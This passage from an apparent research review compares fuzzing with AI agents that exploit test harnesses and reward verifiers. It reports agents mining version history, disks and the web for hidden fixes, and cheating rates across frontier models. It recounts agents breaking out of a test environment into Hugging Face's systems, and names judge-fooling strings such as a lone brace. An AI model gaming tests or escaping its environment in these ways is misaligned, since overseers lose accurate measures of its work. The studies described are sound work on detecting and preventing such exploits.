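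Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, sorted these shortcuts by where the solution comes from. An agent may download the fix or later code from the internet. It may search the project's local version history (the stored record of changes) for changes made after the bug report. It may reproduce a fix it saw in training. The last category covers all other sources, such as a newer copy of the program found by searching the disk.

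Three language models judged each run from its complete log, including the agent's reasoning and command output. For each category of shortcut, each judge decided whether the agent had not tried it, had tried it without benefit, or had obtained hidden information that helped. A judge's most serious finding became its verdict on the run, and Ludwig and colleagues used the majority verdict. If all three verdicts differed, they recorded an unsuccessful attempt.

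They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, and ran each model three times on each task. Before the runs, they removed later changes from the version history. The table shows the results under standard instructions, with and without internet access.

| Model | Internet | Tried a shortcut | Shortcut helped | Shortcut helped and tests passed | Tests passed, all runs |
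|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | yes | 60.7% | 43.8% | 35.7% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | no | 58.7% | 25.2% | 15.2% | 71.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | yes | 84.7% | 71.2% | 63.9% | 87.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | no | 83.3% | 23.9% | 18.6% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | yes | 90.1% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | no | 91.0% | 34.0% | 26.3% | 76.9% |

Cutting off internet access made shortcuts much less successful but hardly changed how often agents tried them. Because the later history had also been removed, many of the remaining successes presumably came from memory, which a container can't block.

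With internet access, Qwen's model passed 89.6% of runs overall and used a shortcut to pass in 72.1% of runs. An added instruction to work independently cut shortcut passes to 5.7%, but the overall pass rate fell only to 76.9%. The model could evidently have solved most of these tasks without help, which is evidence that this model, at least, doesn't look for the answer only when it is stuck.

Agents also searched for ready-made fixes on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 original tasks for which such fixes are less likely to exist. With internet access, the three models tried shortcuts in 55.5% to 89.1% of runs, but the shortcuts helped in only 6.2% to 17.4%.

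The judges' verdicts need some caution, since human reviewers who checked a sample of the Qwen runs agreed with them on 87.8% of attempts. Agreement reached 95% under standard instructions with internet access, but nearly every run in that group contained an attempt, so a judge that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well. When agents were told to work independently, agreement fell as low as 77%. The attempt rates of around 14% in those runs are therefore fairly uncertain, though the drop from around 90% is far too large for judging errors to explain.

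Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, went further in removing the answer. The 20 tasks came from a private collection that has no tasks in common with the public benchmarks, although the underlying projects (Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler toolkit LLVM) are public. Gui blocked the network, deleted later changes from the version history and gave the agents read-only access to files. Nine models tried each task three times. Because there was no answer to find, the study measures attempts to find one, not successes.

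Gui ranks the attempts by how far they depart from ordinary engineering. In the mildest, an agent looks through the version history for changes made after the bug report, or tries to get the fix from the project's website. In more serious attempts, it searches the version-control system's internal storage, where traces of deleted changes can remain. In the most serious, it looks outside the project, for example by searching the whole disk for the hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Nearly every model made at least one attempt. No model made any on two small tasks, one of which was to correct a malformed email address in a copyright notice, and more models tended to make attempts on harder tasks.

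One run by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had to fix a timing error in Linux's networking code, shows how an agent can move between these levels. The agent wrote in its reasoning that benchmarks often copy a project and rewind it to an earlier state, so the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. It looked for later changes and deleted ones, tried the network and searched the disk for another copy of the source code. When none of this worked, it went back to planning its own fix. In another run, GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg had already fixed the bug and tried to download the corrected file. When that failed, it checked whether the download tool was working, looked for later changes in the local copy and then derived a fix from the code.

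Both agents seem to have had an idea of where an answer might be before they looked, which has no equivalent in a fuzzer's mutations. Gui argues that the behaviour is a shortcut learned in training environments that leaked the answers, and not a sign of intelligence. The logs are consistent with that, and different models did use similar sequences of commands. But logs of finished models aren't enough to establish what happened in training, and an agent could also work out from general knowledge of version control that a rewound project may contain later changes.

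Some of the actions Gui counted may have been innocent. An agent that lists the installed software might be looking for a newer copy of the program, or might just want to know what is installed. Gui accepts the innocent explanation for one task, repairing a build system, where all the models examined the installed packages. This was the only task on which Claude Opus 4.8, the ninth model, met any of Gui's criteria. The same doubt applies to other cases where an agent only listed system folders, but hardly to those where it tried to recover deleted changes.

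The two studies also disagree about how to classify code that an agent remembers from the published fix. Ludwig and colleagues count using it as a shortcut, while Gui counts it as honest work because the knowledge was already in the model when the run began. Recall requires no flaw in the test harness, so it is not a harness exploit by the definition used here. Some of the successes in the table, especially those without internet access, would not qualify as harness exploits either.

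### Rates across current models

The highest figures in these studies come from a few open-weight models, but the leading closed models have exploited tests too. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models cybersecurity exercises with explicit limits on what they were allowed to do, and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or broke a stated rule. Every model it tested attempted to cheat at least occasionally. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates over 475 runs of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats such figures as lower bounds because the language model that reads the logs probably misses some cases.

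According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than any other public model it had tested. The model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, which made its abilities almost impossible to measure. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs with cheating.

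By December 2026, models differed widely in how often they cheated. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a reward-hacking benchmark that scores 20 models by the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's front page gives the scores for the newest OpenAI and Google models. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) gives the score for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the scores for Claude and Grok.

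| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

All the models face the same 25 scenarios, so they have the same opportunities to cheat. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% must therefore come mostly from the models or the software that runs them. Differences between companies don't fully explain it, since Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. The figures don't show whether low-scoring models fail to notice the opportunities or notice them and don't take them.

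Gray Swan's category is also wider than harness exploits. Besides tampering with the scorer, it includes reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of compiled files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. This may not have involved any flaw in the scoring.

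An average over scenarios can also hide where the cheating occurs. Suppose a model cheats in 20% of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. Its average would be 0.8% (20% divided by 25), the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's. For someone whose use resembles that scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%.

Such rates also don't reflect how serious the rare cases are. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. In a tally of runs, this would count the same as an agent reading an answer file in its own folder.

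These studies used different tasks, models and definitions of cheating, so their figures can't be read as a trend. *EVILGENIE* found exploits in about 1% or 2% of runs on sound problems in 2025, Ludwig and colleagues found attempts in most runs in 2026, and Gray Swan's lowest rates are around 1%. To isolate a cause, researchers have to vary one condition at a time, as *Reward Hacking Benchmark* does with the length of a chain of tasks.

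### The fuzzer's target and the agent's grader

Fuzzers and agents both succeed when a check accepts input that its designer did not intend, such as an image file with invalid dimensions from a fuzzer or a rewritten test report from an agent. The remedy in both cases is to check external input more carefully.

People run a fuzzer to find failures, whereas an agent's developers want a repaired program, and they grade the agent with the same faulty check it exploits. A fuzzer produces a file that makes a program crash, which an engineer can run again and investigate. An agent's exploit is recorded as a pass, like any correct solution. Finding it requires reading the logs, as Ludwig and colleagues' judges did, or deliberately attacking the scorer, as BenchJack does. An engineer can also run a fuzzer on a verifier to look for wrong answers that it accepts.

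A fuzzer also gets a result after every input, whereas an agent working on a SWE-bench task usually submits one patch, and the scorer runs the deciding tests afterwards. Until then the agent sees file listings, error messages and the results of any tests it runs itself, but not its score, so it can't find an exploit during the run by trying many actions and keeping those that raise the score. If it goes straight to the place where a fix might be stored, the idea must have come from its training or from reasoning about how the test was built.

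## Where the candidate exploits come from

A fuzzer generates its candidates by altering files in its seed corpus. A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities it computes from the text so far. Almost any output is possible, but one exploit may be thousands of times more likely than another.

Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text, sets most of these probabilities. Some of that text discusses cheating on tests. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which they describe as preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues report that training on documents can change how often a model exploits its reward, even if the documents contain no example of an exploit. Documents that only discussed Claude's tendency to exploit its reward could raise or lower the rate.

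Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the prompt both shift the probabilities again. For *Investigating reward hacking*, the non-profit research group EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 13 kinds of exploit for coding problems and tested them on 13 other kinds, with and without a prompt asking for exploits. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The two models were about equally able to exploit the verifiers and differed mainly in how inclined they were to do so.

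### Sampling and selection

Developers often train models with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO. At each step, the model writes a group of, for example, eight responses to the same problem. The algorithm makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. If all eight get the same score, the model learns nothing from that group.

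Reinforcement learning can't reward an exploit that the model never writes. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argues that this training adds no fundamentally new reasoning, and that a trained model stays within what its base model could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that standard training has trouble getting past this limit, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce when none of the model's responses to a problem are correct. But it argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend the limit. Both papers are about honest solutions, but the same limit applies to exploits.

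*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, shows how rare a rewarded behaviour can be at the start. The company had a one-billion-parameter model write stories about an ancient forest. The model earned a hidden reward if its story contained a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Each word was tested in a separate run.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
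|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" at first appeared about once every five steps. Each reward made the word a little more likely, so later steps produced more rewards. By step 100, 47.7% of the stories contained it. Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits are slow to emerge but never impossible. But developers eventually stop training, and an exploit that is rare enough may not have appeared by then.

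### Predicting which flaw training finds first

A verifier usually has several flaws, and Lyu and colleagues tested whether one can predict which flaw a model will exploit first. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one and gave the only reward. Some judges accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The team took 14 families of such answers from earlier research and measured how often seven judges accepted a typical example of each.

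The model almost never wrote these answers by itself; only 19 of its 174,760 responses to candidate problems belonged to any of the 14 families. The researchers therefore planted the families by briefly fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them with answers from each family. They rotated these percentages across three versions of the model so that each family was planted at all three. They then sampled from the fine-tuned models to measure each family's propensity. This let them vary propensity while the judge's false-positive rate stayed the same.

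A pattern's expected number of rewarded exploits per training step is its exposure (propensity times false-positive rate) multiplied by the 256 responses in each step. The researchers recorded this number for every pattern before training, then did 36 main runs of 300 steps each.

At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took hold first. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

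The team then ran a more direct test in which it planted only two patterns at a time. It chose each pair so that one pattern had the higher propensity and the other had the higher false-positive rate. The table shows one run for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Expected rewards per step | Took hold first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim to have used advanced methods | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | yes |
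| A | Claim that a proof exists | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | no |
| B | Lone opening brace | 2.46% | 69% | 4.33 | yes |
| B | "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 1.46 | no |
| C | Claim that a proof exists | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | yes |
| C | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | no |

A second run of each pair had the same winner. Someone who had examined only the judge would have picked the wrong pattern in pairs A and B, and someone who had examined only the model would have picked the wrong one in pair C.

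A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to how well it resisted exploits. One judge classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But the more accurate judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, while the other did so on 13%. On hard problems, the model being judged exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three.

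### How many steps an exploit takes

Suppose a model produces an exploit in 2% of its responses and the verifier accepts it half the time. Exposure is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so 256 responses per step yield an average of 2.56 rewarded exploits. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the patterns took hold after 234 to 804 rewards. If 400 rewards are needed, the exploit should take hold after about 156 steps (400 / 2.56).

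This calculation assumes that the exploit's frequency stays constant until then. But each reward makes the exploit more common, and the winning patterns were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate. The curve that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their runs gives about 107 steps for the same starting point.

Before anyone planted the patterns, the model would have earned fewer than 0.03 rewards per step, even if the judge had accepted every instance of them. At that rate, collecting 400 rewards would take more than 13,000 steps, but the runs lasted only 300 steps. No pattern became established in the three runs without planted examples.

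The figure of 400 does not apply to other training set-ups. "Tuesday" started at about 0.2 rewards per step. At that rate, 100 steps would have given only 20 rewards, yet by then it appeared in nearly half the stories. Among other differences, Prime Intellect set the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, 100 times higher.

### Why only hard problems led to exploits

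In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, exploits took hold only on hard problems, meaning those the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in their problems. In seven pairs, a pattern took hold on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

The way GRPO weighs rewards may explain this. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The resulting number, called the advantage, determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces a response. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response has an advantage of √(7(1 − q) / 8q). An exploit that is the only accepted response in its group has an advantage of about 2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, the exploit's advantage is about 0.54.

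Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of responses on hard problems and nearly two thirds on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. The two sets of problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not fully explain the difference.

Prime Intellect found a different pattern in a related experiment, where the model had to follow rules for writing stories and again earned extra reward for a hidden word. The word spread fastest when the rules were almost impossible to satisfy, but it also spread faster when they were trivially easy than when they were moderately hard. This is probably because the reward for the word was added to the reward for following the rules, so if every story in a group followed them perfectly, only the word could make their rewards differ. With Lyu and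 colleagues' judges, by contrast, an exploit could earn no more than a correct answer.

### Repairs and takeovers

To simulate a repair, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with one pattern blocked. In each run, either another pattern or the original winner took hold, and exposure predicted which one in three of the four. When the researchers blocked the original winner, its successor took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the winner had. The blocked pattern stopped earning rewards, and another that the model was already producing earned them instead, without the training algorithm detecting the block.

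Exposure predicts which exploit becomes common first, but not which one lasts. In three of the four runs with pairs A and B, the losing pattern later replaced the winner. Once the winner fills most of a group, the group's average score approaches the rate at which the judge accepts that pattern. Only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can then become more common, provided the model still produces it.

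These experiments used one small model, maths problems with integer answers, and 14 known patterns, most of them short strings. The planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the paired runs. The results show how selection favours some exploits over others among those a model already produces at a measurable rate. They provide little evidence about how a model would come up with a long exploit that nobody had planted.

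*Maco-RL* (2026) describes longer exploits by coding agents during training, where the exploits could earn rewards. Some models retrieved the fix for a bug from the project's version history, and others copied a finished implementation from leftover build files. This is a documented case of the leaky training environments that Gui suspected, though it doesn't show that the models Gui tested learned the habit this way.

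### A few bad examples in the fine-tuning data

Lyu and colleagues planted their exploits on purpose, but exploits can also get into training data by accident. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Countdown-Code*, using an arithmetic game in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the numbers, the target and a blank for the answer, and another with the test. It can edit both files, so it can pass by changing the target or the test. The reward depends on the test result. A separate check, not used in training, shows whether the arithmetic is correct.

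With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to exploit the test harness, and the other six became better at arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept only solutions that passed the test, which is common practice. But o4-mini had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and those solutions passed the flawed test. The cheating solutions made up about 1.2% of the data, fewer than 200 examples.

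After fine-tuning, the models' cheating rate was still close to zero. During reinforcement learning, it rose to between 80% and 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved more problems honestly than under any other countermeasure they tried.

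A further experiment kept the number of fine-tuning examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated. Three small models took longer to start cheating when the share was 5% than when it was 10% or 20%. We would expect this if exposure to cheating matters, because more cheating examples would make a model more inclined to cheat even though the test is no easier to fool.

But Llama3.1-8B hardly cheated even after fine-tuning on the contaminated data, and some smaller models stayed below 20%. A model's tendency to cheat evidently depends on its earlier training as well as on the examples. EleutherAI's difficulty in training models to exploit flawed verifiers also suggests this. In its reinforcement learning experiments, Qwen 3 models learned to do so very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits.

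The examples may also affect which exploit a model uses. After fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost exclusively by altering the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without such examples, always changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be the only cause.

### Anthropic's production-training study

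In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately supplied models with exploits. They wanted to know how learning to exploit coding tests affects a model's other behaviour. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic team either described the exploits in the prompt or trained the models on synthetic documents about them. The models then practised on vulnerable coding tasks from Anthropic's own training. Those that learned the exploits also misbehaved on unrelated tests.

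Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the experiment with four openly available models. They generated about 70,000 documents, including invented news articles and blog posts, that described three exploits. After training on these documents, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25% to 30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, up from at most 7% before. But without a description in the prompt, the trained models rarely used the exploits on coding tasks, and the original models never did.

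During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models reliably learned to exploit the tests, but neither GPT-OSS model did. When the prompt described the exploits and told the models not to use them, all four still learned them in most configurations. Describing an exploit, even while forbidding it, can evidently make a model try it often enough for training to start reinforcing it.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, combined both methods in a similar experiment with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They put hints about the exploits in every prompt and first trained some versions of the model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The versions trained on these documents exploited the tests in nearly every run after 10 to 15 steps, sooner and more reliably than the versions without this training. The researchers deliberately made the tests incorrect,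 so an honest solution had little chance of earning the reward.

Because these studies supplied the exploits, they don't show whether the models would have found them unaided. But the results show that models differ in how readily they come to use an exploit routinely once they know about it.

### Simulating the spread of an exploit

If training works by sampling and selection, a simple simulation of those two processes should predict how an exploit spreads. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) built such a simulation in *SimHack* and compared it with real training runs on programming puzzles. In most of these runs, a model could earn the reward by writing its own, weaker version of the test. They recorded the onset, the first step at which at least half of the responses were exploits.

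Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs and found that the initial rate of exploits did not determine the onset. A model that began with more exploits sometimes took much longer to reach it. The onset also changed with the order of the problems, the number of responses per problem and the learning rate. This is consistent with the findings of Lyu and colleagues, who compared exploits competing within the same run. Deng and colleagues compared runs with different settings, and the same initial rate can lead to a fast or slow takeover depending on those settings.

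For each problem, SimHack tracks the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, an exploit, or anything else. It samples responses from these probabilities, then updates the probabilities using rules learned from real runs. An exploit on one problem can also make exploits more likely on others. The researchers fitted SimHack to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight different settings. Its error for the median onset averaged 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs with the same settings.

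Deng and colleagues also used SimHack to choose the order of the training problems. Four orders chosen this way delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary ones. Putting easy problems first tended to make the onset earlier, possibly because few legitimate solutions compete with the exploits once only hard problems remain.

SimHack makes good predictions without representing a plan or any reason for cheating. This is fairly strong evidence that an exploit can spread through undirected selection once a model has started to produce it. But SimHack counts accidental and carefully reasoned exploits the same way, so its success can't show which kind the model produced. It also needs real runs to learn from and people to specify what counts as an exploit, so it can't predict a kind of exploit that nobody has seen.

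### A rich seed corpus

The training algorithm is much like a fuzzer that starts from a rich seed corpus. It reinforces whatever the verifier accepts, without any representation of how an exploit works. Its discoveries depend heavily on what the language model already produces, much as a fuzzer given valid image files gets further into an image parser than one given random bytes. The model has already learned patterns from an enormous amount of human writing, and perhaps exploits from another model's answers, so some of its candidates are close to working before the search begins.

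A fuzzer's corpus becomes more varied as it grows, whereas GRPO tends to make a model's responses more alike because one successful exploit displaces the others. Jose and Stastny point out that learning nearly stops once every response in a group uses the exploit, since they all get the same reward. Saving an input also leaves the rest of the fuzzer's corpus unchanged, while rewarding one response changes weights that the model uses for every problem.

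A model can learn something more general than the exploit that earned the reward. Khalifa and colleagues gave a standard set of programming problems to the models they had trained on the arithmetic game. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that a language model judged to be exploits rose from 3% before this training to 38% after it. The model had learned to alter the test in the arithmetic game, but here it copied expected answers into its programs.

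Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the model had developed a general tendency to exploit tests. Alternatively, it might have become worse at honest work and copied whatever numbers were visible. The training record shows only which outputs earned rewards, not how the trained model approaches a new task.

*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems mostly found exploits by chance, while recent models often reason about how a test will grade them and then exploit it on purpose. Some evidence suggests that a single model can change in a similar way during training. EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on examples of exploits and searched the reasoning before each new exploit for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At an early stage, 62.5% of 56 exploits came without any such word, and many looked accidental. At a later stage, only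 16.7% of 192 exploits came without one. This search can miss intentions expressed in other words. The models also learned from examples rather than rewards, so reinforcement learning may not produce the same change.

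## How much undirected search a harness flaw takes to find

Before calling an exploit strategic, we should estimate how quickly a search without any understanding would have found it. If each blind try has a 1 in 100 chance of producing the exploit, 100 tries will find it about 63% of the time, as in the earlier example of parallel runs, so an agent that finds it equally fast hasn't shown any insight. If the chance per try is one in a million, 100 blind tries have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, so undirected search is a poor explanation for an agent finding it that quickly.

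This baseline test works only if one counts every try, including parallel runs, even those the developer discarded, and training attempts that could have reinforced the exploit.

The value of p is harder to settle, because it depends on what the blind search draws from. A fairer baseline than random bytes would be what the same agent writes on similar tasks when it knows nothing about the scoring. Running those outputs through the flawed scorer would show how often an agent gets an undeserved pass by accident. Random bytes almost never form a working program, so against that baseline every working program would look like the result of strategy. For example, even if the configuration file that makes SWE-bench report every test as passed needed only 20 particular bytes, a program writing random bytes would need more than 10^48 tries on average to produce them.

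### Fuzzing the verifier

In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) measured how easily a simple search, without a language model, finds flaws in verifiers. Ray wrote deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic problems, short Python functions and tool calls, which are structured requests from a model to another program, for example to schedule a meeting. The arithmetic verifier accepts the first number it finds anywhere in the answer. The code verifier runs only the visible tests and also accepts a program that just prints the expected text. The tool-call verifier checks that the required fields are present but ignores their values.

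Ray paired each faulty verifier with a strict one and gave both the same answers. A fuzzer had produced these by altering existing answers in set ways, such as adding a contradictory result, repeating a field or hardcoding the visible tests. The table shows averages over ten rounds, each with a different random selection of answers.

| Task | Wrong answers per round | Faulty verifier accepted | Strict verifier accepted |
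|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 120 | 83.2% | 0% |
| Tool calls | 500 | 86.9% | 0% |
| Code | 100 | 55.7% | 0% |

In another experiment, Ray drew answers from a fixed pool of templates and counted the queries needed to find an exploit. Two queries were enough in 94 of 100 trials on arithmetic and 98 of 100 on tool calls, and four were enough in every trial. No trial produced an exploit against a strict verifier. These results don't require any learning between queries. If each draw had about a 75% chance of success, at least one of two draws would succeed 94% of the time (1 − 0.25²), and with an 86% chance, the figure would be 98%.

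Ray also repaired the verifiers one check at a time. The results for the tool-call verifier show how much longer a blind search takes as p falls. The last column is calculated for a search that picks wrong answers at random from the same 500.

| Checks in place | Wrong answers accepted, out of 500 | Average tries until one is accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields present | 437 | 1.1 |
| + correct tool name | 374 | 1.3 |
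| + correct values | 187 | 2.7 |
| + no extra fields | 124 | 4.0 |
| + no repeated fields | 62 | 8.1 |
| + nothing but the request itself | 0 | none found |

Even with five of the six checks in place, a blind search of this pool would need only about eight tries. The number of tries is therefore a poor measure of how well a verifier is hardened, unless the reader also knows how many candidates target the remaining flaw.

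Feedback made the search even more efficient. Ray kept the answers that the faulty verifier accepted and the strict one rejected, then mutated them, much as a fuzzer builds on its seed corpus. After one round, on all three tasks, every new candidate was an exploit, compared with 51% to 89% before. This loop had an advantage over a model in training because it could use the strict verifier.

Two other methods received only the faulty verifier's reward. One kept and mutated high-scoring templates. The other was a minimal form of reinforcement learning with a single adjustable number for each template. On arithmetic and tool calls, both reached average rewards of about 0.97 or more, although the strict verifiers accepted only 15% to 18% of the final answers. When the strict verifiers supplied the reward, 76% to 92% of the final answers were correct. The numbers adjusted by the reinforcement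 learning method can't represent why a template works, so an optimizer doesn't need to understand a flaw to exploit it.

### Knowledge in the template pool

The main weakness of Ray's experiment as a baseline is that Ray planted the bugs and built the templates around those types of bug. For example, one verifier accepts printed text as proof that a program works, and one group of templates prints the expected text. The search was blind, but the templates it drew from already contained most of the knowledge needed to succeed. Ray acknowledges that the templates do not represent what a trained language model would write.

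In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, about one in 9,200 of the small model's responses belonged to a known exploit family before the researchers planted any exploits. Even a judge that accepted every such response would have had to read thousands to find the first exploit, whereas Ray's search usually needed one or two.

Ray also tested three verifiers that others had written. One of them, math-verify, accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all ten, the correct value appeared in a sentence but not in the required final-answer format, which one could reasonably call a disagreement about format rather than a bug. A verifier built on the algebra software SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 answers in the full set, compared with 90 for math-verify. The third, jsonschema, rejected all 80 tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them, so the result doesn't measure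 how well it checks their contents. Real verifiers may well have a much lower p than Ray's faulty ones, though three examples are too few to tell.

A language model's training data can supply knowledge, as Ray's templates do. If random sampling from a model produces a working exploit after ten tries, that model needs little search to find the exploit, perhaps because its training data describes it. The baseline test would then count against a claim of strategy, but it wouldn't show that the exploit was an accident.

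### Long chains without a reward

Most of Ray's bugs take one step to exploit. Suppose instead that an exploit requires three independent steps, that a blind try gets each one right once in 100 times, and that there is no sign of progress until all three are right. By the 1/p^k rule for fuzzers, a blind search needs about a million tries. Only about one in 100,000 blind searches would complete the chain within ten tries. An agent that completes a long chain quickly is therefore much better evidence against undirected search than one that finds a single-step exploit.

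The argument is sensitive to its assumptions. The steps are rarely independent, since an agent that has opened a folder of tests is more likely to edit a file in it. If the second and third steps each have a one in ten chance once the previous step is done, the average number of tries falls from a million to 10,000. An observer would also have been just as impressed by a different exploit. If the test harness allows 50 different chains that each take a million tries on average, a blind search needs about 20,000 tries to complete any one of them.

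An agent also gets feedback that does not come from the score. If it lists a folder and sees a file whose name suggests expected answers, it no longer has to guess where the answers are. If the listing makes that step certain, the remaining two steps need about 10,000 tries. A fuzzer couldn't use the listing unless somebody had programmed it to treat certain file names as progress, much as IJON needed a person to annotate Mario's position. An agent that recognizes the file name as useful is relying on what it knows about tests. Using such clues is some evidence against blind search, though the knowledge may be only a habit learned in training.

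Tries made in training also count. One of Lyu and colleagues' training runs put 76,800 responses through the verifier. If each response had a one-in-a-million chance of containing the full chain, the probability of it appearing at least once in such a run would be about 7%. With ten million responses, it would almost certainly appear. Training could then make the whole chain common, and a later agent would perform it immediately. But a single appearance might not be enough, since the patterns in their study took hold only after hundreds of rewards.

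A model that has memorized an exploit doesn't have to find each step separately. If it has read a description of all three steps, it might produce them together in, say, one of 50 runs, because recalling the first makes the others likely too. The exploit is then effectively a single step with p = 1/50. So when an agent quickly completes a long chain without any reward along the way, undirected search is an unlikely explanation only if the chain is new to the model. If the model may have seen the chain, the agent's speed isn't enough to tell recall from strategy.

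### Estimating what a search has missed

The baseline test covers one exploit at a time. Statistics from ecology can estimate how many kinds of exploit a search has not yet found. Böhme's STADS framework applies these statistics to fuzzing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species.

The earlier rule estimates the discovery probability as f1/n, where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n tries. It is called the Good-Turing estimator, and Alan Turing developed it while breaking Enigma codes. A kind with probability p turns up exactly once in n tries with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). It adds p(1 − p)^n to the discovery probability, since it must be absent from the first n tries and appear in the next. Dividing the first expression by n gives almost exactly the second when p is small. Summing over all kinds shows that f1/n is, on average, very close to the discovery probability.

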